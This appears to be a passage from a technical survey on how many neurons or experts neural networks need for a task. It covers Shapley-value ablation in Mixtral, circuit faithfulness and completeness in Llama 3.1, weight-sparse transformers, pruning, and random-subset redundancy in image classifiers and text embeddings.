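The scores for single digits depend partly on what the network answers when every hidden neuron is set to zero. The output then depends only on the biases, so the network gives the same answer for every image, and its accuracy is 100% on one digit and 0% on the other nine. Shapley values add up to the difference between intact and fully ablated performance, so the contributions to that one digit must add up to zero or less, however well the intact network recognizes it. If the biases favoured the same digit in most training runs, the ranking of digits would partly reflect this default answer.

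### One important expert in Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues used the same method on Mixtral 8x7B, with its 256 experts as the units. The model sends each token to two of the eight experts in every layer. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, the choice of experts follows syntax more than subject matter. *EAC-MoE* (2025) found that, on two datasets, the model used all but a few experts about equally often.

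The experts' contributions were much less even. Dixit and colleagues measured them on arithmetic with large numbers, identifying the language of a sentence and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one processor. Experts in the early layers contributed to all three tasks, while those in later layers were more specialized.

One expert, expert 3 in layer 1, stood out in every task. Layer numbering starts at zero, so this is the model's second layer. Removing the expert reduced average accuracy from 87.8% by 16%. The paper does not state whether this means percentage points or a proportion, so accuracy fell to about 72% or 74%. Removing the other seven experts in that layer had no significant effect, so within the layer this one expert is sufficient for these tasks.

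Dixit and colleagues ranked the experts by their contributions to the arithmetic tasks, then removed some and tested the model on GSM8K, a harder set of school math word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them. Removing the lowest-ranked expert improved accuracy slightly, and removing the lowest five reduced it by 4%. Removing the lowest 70, over a quarter of all the experts, reduced it by only 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert reduced accuracy by about as much as removing those 70, and with the top 40 removed, the model solved none of the problems.

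These results show large differences between experts, but they don't establish that the model can do without the 70 lowest-ranked ones. The ranking came from sums, and an expert that does little for sums may help the model process word problems. Several experts may also perform the same function, so each ranks low even though the model needs at least one of them.

Other ways of choosing experts can remove more of them. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) removed two of the eight experts in each layer of Mixtral, 64 in all, and the average score on a set of general benchmarks fell by about 2.9 points. Removing four per layer, half of the experts, lowered the average by about 7.1 points. These losses are not directly comparable with those on GSM8K because the benchmarks are different. But they show that the model can keep most of its general performance with half of its experts, if the experts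 are well chosen.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same important expert by looking for experts with extremely large outputs, in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They found only one in Mixtral, which they also label expert 3 of layer 1. Its largest output was 5,600, compared with 302 for the next expert. Removing it reduced the average score over nine benchmarks from 67.8% to 49.4%, while removing a random expert had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, removing ten such experts out of 15,677 reduced average accuracy from 75.6% to 1.8%.

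Su and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of what they mean. The expert's large outputs enter the residual stream and create these sinks. Without the expert, the sinks collapse and attention in later layers is badly disturbed. The expert's high contribution to arithmetic therefore probably has little to do with arithmetic itself. A Shapley value measures how much a task depends on a unit, so it can be high for a unit that only keeps the rest of the network working.

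Su and colleagues report a fall on GSM8K from 57.3% to 24.3%, a much larger loss than Dixit and colleagues report after removing one high-ranked expert. Dixit and colleagues do not identify the expert they removed in that test. They also used a version of Mixtral tuned to follow instructions and stored at reduced precision, while Su and colleagues used the base model.

Some newer methods use the name of the Shapley value but score units without removing any. Zhang (2026), in *SHAPE*, scores experts from a record of which ones the model selects together for each token. A combination counts as more valuable the more often the model selects it, but an expert loses credit if its partners also appear together in many other combinations. Zhang reports competitive accuracy in three recent models after removing 20% or 40% of their experts without retraining, so the scores are useful for compression.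 But they measure how the model selects experts, not how its answers depend on them. Such a method could overlook an expert that the model rarely selects but needs.

### Why even contributions do not reveal redundancy

Dixit and colleagues found that contributions in small digit classifiers are more even without L1 or L2 regularization than with it. They conclude from the index that networks tend to distribute functions evenly across neurons by default, but their results support only a limited version of this. "By default" here means without a penalty on the weights, and many networks in practical use are trained with one. Contributions are also very uneven in Inception-v3 and Mixtral, which is a reason not to extend the conclusion to large models.

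Even where contributions are perfectly even, the index can't tell us how many neurons the task needs. In both six-neuron layers from the opening section, the one with copies and the one with six different parts, every Shapley value is $\tfrac16$, so

$$D = \frac{-6\cdot\frac16\log\frac16}{\log 6} = 1$$

Both layers get the highest possible score for distributed computation, even though the layer with copies needs only two neurons and the other needs all six. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal redundancy, and suggest also measuring interactions between pairs of neurons. Their removal experiments are more informative than the index because they show directly that 40 of the 200 neurons in an unregularized layer are enough for nearly its full performance.

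The samples that MSA collects contain enough information to distinguish the two layers. If we add neurons in random order to the layer with copies, the task begins to work at the second neuron in 60% of orders, at the third in 30% and at the fourth in 10%. In the layer with six parts, it always begins to work at the sixth. A record of performance at each step would show this difference, but the Shapley value averages over the steps, which removes it.

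## Small sets of neurons chosen for one task

A more direct way to find out how many neurons are enough for a task is to choose a set of them, ablate all the others and measure how well the network still performs the task. In research on language models, the chosen set is usually a circuit. Arora and colleagues treat a circuit $C$ as a graph whose nodes are units, such as neurons, and whose edges represent one unit's causal influence on another.

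### Faithfulness and completeness

Let $m(C)$ be the average performance when we ablate every node outside the circuit, and $m(\overline{C})$ the performance when we ablate the circuit and leave the other nodes intact. The intact model has performance $m(M)$, and the model with all nodes ablated has performance $m(\varnothing)$. Two scores then describe the circuit:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

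Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps on its own. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed. Confusingly, a lower completeness score is better, and a score of 0 means the circuit is complete because the rest of the model cannot do the task without it.

The six-neuron layer with three copies each of signals A and B has sets with every combination of extreme values:

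| Set | Faithfulness | Completeness | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1$ | 1 | 0 | The set can do the task and the other neurons cannot |
| $a_1, b_1$ | 1 | 1 | The set and the other neurons can each do the task |
| $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | 0 | 0 | Neither can do the task without the other |
| $a_1$ | 0 | 1 | The set cannot do the task and the other neurons can |

A set that is both faithful and complete therefore leaves no adequate second copy of the computation outside it, though it can leave out copies of parts of the computation. The four neurons in the top row leave out $b_2$ and $b_3$, which hold signal B but are no use without A. The set can also contain spare copies, such as $a_2$ and $a_3$. Requiring completeness makes the count larger when there is redundancy. The smallest sufficient set in this layer has two neurons, but the smallest set that is also complete has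 four, because it must include every copy of at least one signal.

Neither faithfulness nor completeness means much alone. The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1, and ablating a single necessary neuron is enough to bring completeness to 0, however many other neurons the task needs. Scores can also go above 1 or below 0. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that faithfulness exceeds 1 when the ablated neurons were, on balance, suppressing the right answer.

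### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on short sentence openings that need a verb next. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some of the four templates add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". Each sentence had a partner that called for the other form of the verb. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 held-out pairs to test them. They measured performance by the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two verb forms:

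$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct form}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong form})$$

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect from a gradient. If $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on a sentence and $v(x')$ its activation on the partner sentence, the attribution score is the average over pairs of

$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

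A neuron scores highly if its activation depends on whether the subject is singular or plural and if the model's preference depends on that activation. Their method, RelP, calculates the gradient on a linearized version of the model, which treats steps such as the attention pattern as constants for each sentence. This requires only one backward pass. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons in the original model, replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, and varied the number of neurons they kept. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were both nearly perfect on average over the four templates.

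The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or $32 \times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752$ in total. Two hundred neurons would be about one in 2,300. But each node is a neuron at one token position, so for a five-word opening the search covered over two million nodes, and the same neuron can appear more than once. For "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring nodes include neuron 12056 of layer 19, which responds to plural subjects in English, at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

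These nodes are also involved in different stages of the task. At the subject and the preposition, they are mostly middle-layer neurons that represent whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last noun, where the model predicts the verb, they are mostly late-layer neurons that represent whether the verb is singular or plural. Several neurons at this last position have high scores: the top one scores 0.52, and the next four score between 0.25 and 0.36. So the preference for the right verb seems to be a sum of many contributions, and the number of neurons a circuit needs depends on how much of that preference it has to reproduce.

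This count excludes the attention heads. Under Arora and colleagues' definition, ablation changes only the nodes outside the circuit, so when the nodes are MLP neurons, all the attention heads keep working. They probably matter a great deal here, because only attention can carry the grammatical number of "secretaries" forward to the position of "cars". The baseline $m(\varnothing)$ also has working attention heads, so a faithfulness near 1 means that 200 neurons supply nearly everything the MLP neurons add to what attention can do without them, not that the 200 could do the task alone.

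A small set of neurons can also have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues removed connections instead of neurons, and had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just over 80%.

### One neuron in a question about capitals

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions that need more reasoning than verb agreement, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to follow instructions. Each question takes two steps. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for example, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For this question, 257 neurons had an attribution score of at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. The researchers hand-picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of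 a capital.

They tested the groups by steering, which multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen factor. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. They then steered only neuron 8079 of layer 23, from the group for saying a capital, on all 50 questions, with factors from 0 to 2. In a majority of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

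So one neuron can have a large effect on a task that involves hundreds. The wrong answer shows that the model still gets from Dallas to Texas and only fails to go on to the capital. The 257 neurons are the high contributors above a chosen cutoff, and the 23 are the ones that people could most easily interpret. Steering does not test whether either set is sufficient to answer the question with the other neurons ablated.

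### The same computation in different units

The way an MLP block calculates its output helps to explain why circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The output $\mathbf{m}$ is a weighted combination of the hidden neurons' activations $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{m} = W\mathbf{h}$$

If only one hidden neuron is active, the output is that neuron's activation multiplied by its column of $W$, which is usually nonzero in all of the thousands of output coordinates. For the same model, task and signal, a circuit of hidden neurons therefore needs only one node to preserve the signal, while a circuit of output coordinates needs nearly all of them.

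Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers developed SAEs because they expected single neurons to be a poor basis for circuits. Neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits with an older attribution method, integrated gradients, but the two were about equally small with RelP. Part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage therefore came from the selection method. SAE circuits may also look smaller than they are, because an SAE does not reproduce the activations exactly and Arora and colleagues allowed its whole error to enter the circuit as a node.

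For verb agreement, the neuron circuits were not much larger than the SAE circuits. Under superposition, they should have been, because each feature is a direction across many neurons, and a task that depends on a few features should therefore need many neurons but only a few SAE features. This is evidence against the features for this task being spread thinly over a large part of the layer. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters.

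A small circuit can include neurons that have more than one function. One of the highest-scoring neurons for agreement, neuron 11158 of layer 30, has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron with several functions can still be easy to use on a narrow task, because the inputs that would cause confusion are absent. The earlier example of three features on two neurons works the same way as long as only one feature is present at a time. A narrow benchmark can therefore give a small circuit even in a network with a lot of superposition.

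Korznikov and colleagues provide a direct example of superposition. They trained a small language model with very few active neurons, then trained a dense MLP to reproduce what one of its sparse MLPs did. Each neuron in the dense MLP combined about 150 neurons from the sparse one.

### Training a model to have small circuits

The size of a circuit also depends on how the model was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

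They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token ($e^{-0.15}\approx 0.86$). The search learned which nodes to keep and fixed the others at their average values. Circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same general performance. Ablating only the circuit severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

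This factor of 16 is for edges, not neurons. Gao and colleagues also use "node" for each point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, so a neuron with one input and one output counts as three nodes and two edges. Their circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges but only two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark and the other identifies its type. The attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

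Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

Sparse weights did not remove all redundancy either. In the circuit for counting nested brackets, two attention layers wrote highly correlated signals to the same channel. Replacing the later signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier one increased the loss on general code by only 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when the later signal was set to zero. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

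Limiting the number of active neurons, instead of the number of weights, can also produce small circuits. The language model of Korznikov and colleagues has 8,192 neurons in each of its five MLP layers but allows only eight per layer to be active on any token. For the opening "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of the probability that the whole model gave it. Without those 11, the model still gave "eat" 20% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more openings. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95%, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits only has to work for a single sentence, which is much less demanding than reproducing verb agreement over a whole set of sentences.

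### One task, one token and all the rest

A model that needs 200 neurons for verb agreement may need nearly all its neurons for all its tasks combined. If each task used 200 neurons and no two tasks shared any, the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would be enough for about 2,300 tasks. Tasks do share some neurons, but a model that writes in many languages and answers questions on many subjects performs a large number of tasks.

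The number of neurons active at once lies between the number used for one task and the number used for all tasks. *BitSparse* (2026) examined Nemotron-H-8B, a language model whose activation function outputs zero for negative inputs. On average, 92.73% of the activations in its MLP layers were zero, so about 7% of the neurons were active on each token. In a much smaller, 162-million-parameter model, about half the activations were zero at the start of training, and this share soon rose to 82%.

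Training with a penalty that favours sparsity can reduce activity much further. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an average of fewer than 30 active neurons per layer in models trained this way. The number varied between layers and tokens, and was lowest in the first two layers.

Many current language models use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so the number of neurons counted as active depends on the cutoff chosen. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test how much sparsity such models can tolerate, and found that the potential for sparsity grows with model size.

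A neuron that outputs zero on a token doesn't affect how the model processes that token, so ablating it there loses nothing. The active neurons are therefore a sufficient set for that token, though not necessarily the smallest one. The next token needs a different set. If each token activated a random 7.27% of the neurons, over 99% of them would have been active at least once after 62 tokens. Real activations are not random in this way, but the calculation shows that a model can use few neurons on each token and still need almost all of them overall.

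Width pruning makes a network's layers permanently narrower, so every task has to use the units that remain. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) applied it to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. After 15% width pruning and no further training, LLaVA kept 90.87% of its performance. Removing whole layers in the same proportion left only 72.22%. At a higher pruning ratio both methods failed, and scores on two of the benchmarks fell to nearly zero.

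How many neurons can be pruned depends on how they are chosen. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compared four ways of ranking the MLP neurons of Llama 3.2 models by their weights. Three of them caused a catastrophic loss of performance immediately after pruning. The fourth, which ranks a neuron by the difference between its largest and smallest incoming weights, did not. A poor result can therefore mean that the method removed the wrong neurons, rather than that the model needs all of them.

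How much can be pruned also depends on the model. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) pruned ten language models and found that older, larger ones such as OPT-30B kept nearly constant scores on reasoning tasks up to a pruning ratio of 50–60%. The scores of newer and smaller models, such as LLaMA-3.2-3B, fell at lower ratios. These ratios may not be fractions of neurons, since many pruning methods remove single weights, and a network can lose half its weights while still using every neuron.

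Training a model again after pruning lets the remaining neurons change, so it is a different test from pruning alone. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four language models and retrained them to control household devices. Even with this retraining, the dense models tolerated only a small amount of pruning before deteriorating sharply, while mixture-of-experts models tolerated substantially more. The pruned models lost the specific details of a command before its general intention.

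The gap between 200 neurons for one task and at least 85% of a model's width for all tasks is probably real, but the methods explain part of its size. Circuit searches choose neurons for the specific task and fix the others at average values that are still useful. Width pruning removes neurons entirely, and some pruning methods rank neurons without measuring how they behave.

### Do templates and averages make circuits look small?

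Every sentence in the agreement benchmark needs a verb next. Neurons that signal this have similar activations on all the sentences, so replacing those activations with their averages preserves the signal, and the circuit does not have to produce it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method.

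The performance measure narrows the agreement task further because it compares only two forms of one verb. A circuit could get a perfect score even if the ablated model would output some other word. The objection is therefore correct about what the figure means, which is that about 200 neurons are enough to choose between singular and plural while the rest of the model is held in a state suitable for such sentences.

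Pairs of similar sentences can hide part of a task in the same way. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the two programs in each pair use the same variable name. Replacing one program's activations with the other's leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing activations with their averages over general Python code, which removes signals that are constant within one task. Their circuits were still small, but the models had been trained to have small circuits.

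Arora and colleagues repeated their comparison with zero ablation, which also removes constant signals, and hidden neurons still gave the sparsest circuits. This supports their claim about which units to count, but the figure of 200 comes from mean ablation.

Neither mean ablation nor zero ablation consistently produces smaller circuits. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* found smaller circuits with mean ablation. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of Gao and colleagues' work, found that zero ablation usually needed far fewer nodes. About 10 were enough to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, compared with about 100 under mean ablation.

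A more serious problem is that the search still worked when the replication's author changed the pronoun task into nonsense that the model had no reason to have learned. The right word became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. With so many nodes to choose from, a search can assemble a small set that does a task even if the intact model does it differently or not at all.

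Part of the explanation is a normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before the output. If many nodes each push slightly towards the right answer, a circuit with only a few of them gives a weak signal. But ablating the others also shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling makes the signal strong again. When the replication fixed the scale at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. A small circuit can therefore seem to be enough for a task even when the model's computation is spread over many nodes.

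Templates allowed another error. In sentences with two names, the pronoun had to match the first name, and the sentences used in the search always had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but when both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, compared with 81% from the full model.

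These problems probably affect the agreement result less. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution rather than searching for the set with the best score, and the replication's author expects this to make circuits more faithful. Mean ablation should also keep the residual stream closer to its normal size than zero ablation does. Completeness is further evidence, since ablating the 200 neurons in an otherwise intact model removed nearly all of the preference that the MLP neurons supply. The model therefore relies on at least some of them. But the held-out sentences came from the same templates as the training sentences, and a circuit that relied on a shortcut would pass that test too.

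A commenter on the replication suspects, but had not checked, that recent work on neurons has a similar problem. Ablating many nodes at once can give almost any result, because the harmful effects of some ablations may cancel those of others. The commenter proposes ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them. A circuit that depends on this cancellation would then fail for some subsets.

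## When a random subset of units is enough

When a search finds a small set of units that does a task, the success may be due to the search itself. A random set avoids this problem because nobody chose it for its performance. If nearly every random set of a certain size can do the task, the necessary information must be available in many parts of the layer.

We can put a number on this. Suppose a layer has $W$ neurons, and a random set of $k$ neurons succeeds with probability $p$. If we shuffle the neurons and divide them into $W/k$ groups of $k$, each group is a random set, so on average $pW/k$ of the groups succeed. At least one division must do as well as the average. The layer therefore contains at least

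$$p\,\frac{W}{k}$$

sufficient sets with no neurons in common. In the six-neuron layer with three copies each of signals A and B, random sets of three succeed with probability 0.9. This gives 1.8, so the layer must contain two separate sufficient sets, such as $a_1, a_2, b_1$ and $a_3, b_2, b_3$.

We learn less when a random subset fails than when one succeeds, because a smaller subset may still be enough. Suppose three neurons in a layer of 512 each contain all the information the task needs and the others contain none. Any one of these three is then enough for the task, but 73% of random sets of 50 neurons include none of them.

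### Random chunks of the last hidden layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, called a chunk, and set the layer's other neurons to zero without retraining any weights. They drew 500 random chunks of each size.

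One network had four fully connected hidden layers and judged whether MNIST digits were odd or even. The others were Wide-ResNet-28 networks, which classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Above a critical chunk size, accuracy on the training images stayed close to 100%:

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical chunk size | Separate chunks of that size |
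|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

These sizes are approximate, and an appendix to the paper gives 64 and 128 for the two CIFAR networks. They also refer to training images. On new images, larger chunks continued to do better. If $w$ is the chunk size and $\text{error}_\infty$ is the error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks, the test error above the critical size followed

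$$\text{error}(w)-\text{error}_\infty \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}$$

Halving the excess error therefore takes four times as many neurons. By this rule, a chunk of 100 neurons from the CIFAR-10 layer has about 2.3 times the excess error of all 512. Averaging more independent measurements reduces uncertainty at the same rate, so Doimo and colleagues think extra neurons mostly provide further noisy estimates of the same features. Below the critical size, the error fell faster because an added neuron could still provide a feature that the chunk lacked.

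They tested this explanation by trying to predict the activations of the whole layer, $x^{(W)}$, from those of a chunk, $x^{(w)}$. They used a linear map $A$:

$$\hat{x}^{(W)} = A\,x^{(w)}$$

Chunks of about the critical size or larger predicted nearly all the variation in the layer, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. With smaller chunks, the errors were correlated, as expected when a chunk lacks a signal that many other neurons carry. Doimo and colleagues therefore call chunks above the critical size clones, meaning copies of the same representation that differ only by small, independent noise.

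### Weight decay and zero training error

Doimo and colleagues found clones in wide layers only when the network reached zero error on the training images and was trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

When the CIFAR-10 network was trained without weight decay, the error of its chunks no longer followed the square-root rule, and the errors in reconstructing the layer stayed correlated throughout training. This means the chunks still lacked signals that other neurons had, though they could still have been useful.

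With weight decay, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 images. Chunks of 128 and 256 neurons reached it during the next 20 passes, so the layer kept becoming more redundant after the full network had fitted the data.

The other evidence comes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Doimo and colleagues widened a ResNet50 classifier until its last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, but it still misclassified about 8% of the training images. That layer had no clones, and even 4,096 of its neurons could not reconstruct the whole layer well. However, the network's weight decay was $4\times10^{-5}$, less than a tenth of the $5\times10^{-4}$ in the CIFAR-10 networks, so the comparison doesn't establish that training error alone made the difference.

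The task alone does not determine how many neurons a random subset needs, because the rest of the network matters too. Widening only the last hidden layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network did not lower its test error. In DenseNet40, a different design, narrowing the last layer to 128 neurons while keeping the earlier layers wide reduced the critical chunk size from a few hundred neurons to about 16.

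Removing random units may also do less harm in the last hidden layer than across a whole network. Inception-v3, for example, failed after Ghorbani and Zou removed a random 10% of its filters. When units are removed from several layers, the errors can compound, because each layer passes its errors to the next.

### A new readout for each subset

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) also kept random neurons from the last hidden layer, but they trained a new linear probe on each subset. They used networks pre-trained on ImageNet and tested them on other image datasets. In ResNet50, a probe on a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons (about 410) had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of that of a probe on the full layer.

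They define diffused redundancy as the fraction of neurons that we can discard at random while keeping, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. If $f$ is the smallest number of neurons that keeps this share, then

$$\mathrm{DR} = 1-\frac{f}{W}$$

ResNet50 has a DR of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 when the share is 90%, so about 205 neurons are enough. Converting their other results in the same way gives these approximate counts:

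| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

The counts are coarse because Nanda and colleagues tested only some subset sizes, with five random draws of each. Still, CIFAR-10 needs between 100 and 205 neurons in layers that range from 384 to 4,096 neurons. The wider layers can lose a larger fraction mainly because they have more neurons. The tasks with about 100 classes need more neurons than CIFAR-10, and the number varies much more between networks.

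Training on a larger version of ImageNet, or on images altered to mislead the network (adversarial training), increased diffused redundancy. Dropout and a penalty on correlated activations made almost no difference. A ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer needed about 90% of them to come close to full accuracy.

When Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, a few classes lost much more accuracy than the rest. A subset of neurons that keeps 90% of the average accuracy can therefore keep much less than 90% on some classes.

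Retraining the readout makes the test easier. Suppose four neurons carry combinations of two signals, $s$ and $t$:

$$n_1=s,\qquad n_2=t,\qquad n_3=s+t,\qquad n_4=s-t$$

The task is to tell whether $s$ is positive, and the network calculates $s$ as $\tfrac13(n_1+n_3+n_4)$. Any two neurons determine both signals, so a readout retrained on any of the six pairs succeeds. With the original weights, only the pairs $(n_1, n_2)$ and $(n_3, n_4)$ always give the right sign. If we keep $n_2$ and $n_3$, for example, the original readout gives $\tfrac13(s+t)$, which has the wrong sign whenever $t$ has the opposite sign to $s$ and a larger magnitude.

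This difference helps explain why ResNet50 appears redundant in one study and not in the other. Nanda and colleagues tested whether a new readout could recover most of the accuracy, whereas Doimo and colleagues tested whether the original readout still worked and required a clone to have close to zero training error. Nanda and colleagues also found that random subsets performed well on ImageNet itself, so easier tasks are not the whole explanation.

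### Copies and mixtures

None of the four neurons above is a copy of another, yet any two of them contain everything the layer represents. A random subset can therefore be enough either because the layer contains many exact copies of each signal or because it mixes a few signals in different proportions across many neurons.

The number of signals is related to the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe where a layer's activations lie. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two even when it is curled up in a three-dimensional room. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, describes a method that estimates it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each data point and its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over a small region of dimension $d$, then

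$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>x\right)=x^{-d}$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest for a quarter of points in two dimensions, but for fewer than one in 4,000 in 12 dimensions. The estimated dimensions of the layers in Doimo and colleagues' experiments were 2 for digit parity, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100, far below the number of neurons.

Copies and mixtures would need different numbers of neurons. Suppose a layer carries 12 independent signals without noise. If each neuron holds a different general mixture of all 12, any 12 neurons are enough to reconstruct the layer. If each neuron is a copy of one signal, a random set has to include at least one copy of every signal. In a large layer with equally many copies of each, this takes on average about

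$$12\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{12}\right)\approx 37$$

neurons. The critical size for CIFAR-10 was larger than either number. Noise could explain this, and so could curvature, because a curved surface can need more neurons for a linear reconstruction than its intrinsic dimension suggests.

The square-root rule does not settle the question either. With the original readout, a random set of mixed neurons leaves some interference from unwanted signals, like the $t$ in $\tfrac13(s+t)$, which also tends to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{w}$. The linear reconstruction also works in both cases, because the map can combine as many neurons as necessary. Doimo and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that whole chunks duplicate each other, but not that individual neurons do.

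A better test would be to predict each neuron from the single neuron most similar to it, and then from a combination of several. One neuron is enough for a good prediction if the layer consists of copies, but a combination is needed if it consists of mixtures.

Nanda and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. With more than about 20% of the layer's neurons, a random subset did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Both copies and mixtures could produce this result. But random neurons also did much better than random projections, in which each coordinate combines all the neurons with random weights. If the layer held only a few noiseless signals, the two should do about equally well, so individual neurons may have some special importance. However, the probes all used the same training settings, which may have suited the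 neurons better than the projections.

### Removing dimensions from text embeddings

Text embeddings provide a similar test for language. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called dimensions, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) removed half the dimensions at random from the embeddings of six models. They repeated this ten times for each model, and the results varied little between draws.

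On 12 classification tasks, the shortened embeddings kept between 95% and 98% of their original performance. On retrieval (finding the documents that match a query), five models kept about 95% or more. The sixth, Contriever, kept 87.3%, slightly below the 90% the paper claims for all its models.

Classification trains a new classifier on the shortened embeddings, while retrieval compares them directly with a fixed formula, usually cosine similarity. That formula adds up products over all the dimensions, and when a sum has many terms, a random half of them often adds up to about half the total. Retrieval can therefore still work after the dimensions are removed, even if no two dimensions contain the same information.

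Takeshita and colleagues looked for redundancy by measuring correlations between embedding dimensions. As they trained two models, the correlations fell, but the share of performance that half-length embeddings kept hardly changed. They conclude that correlation does not explain why embeddings withstand being shortened. But the average correlation can be low even when many dimensions are copies of each other. If a layer has 12 equal groups of exact copies and no correlation between groups, only about one pair in 12 is correlated, so the average is about 0.08. They measured an average of about 0.09 in one of the models.

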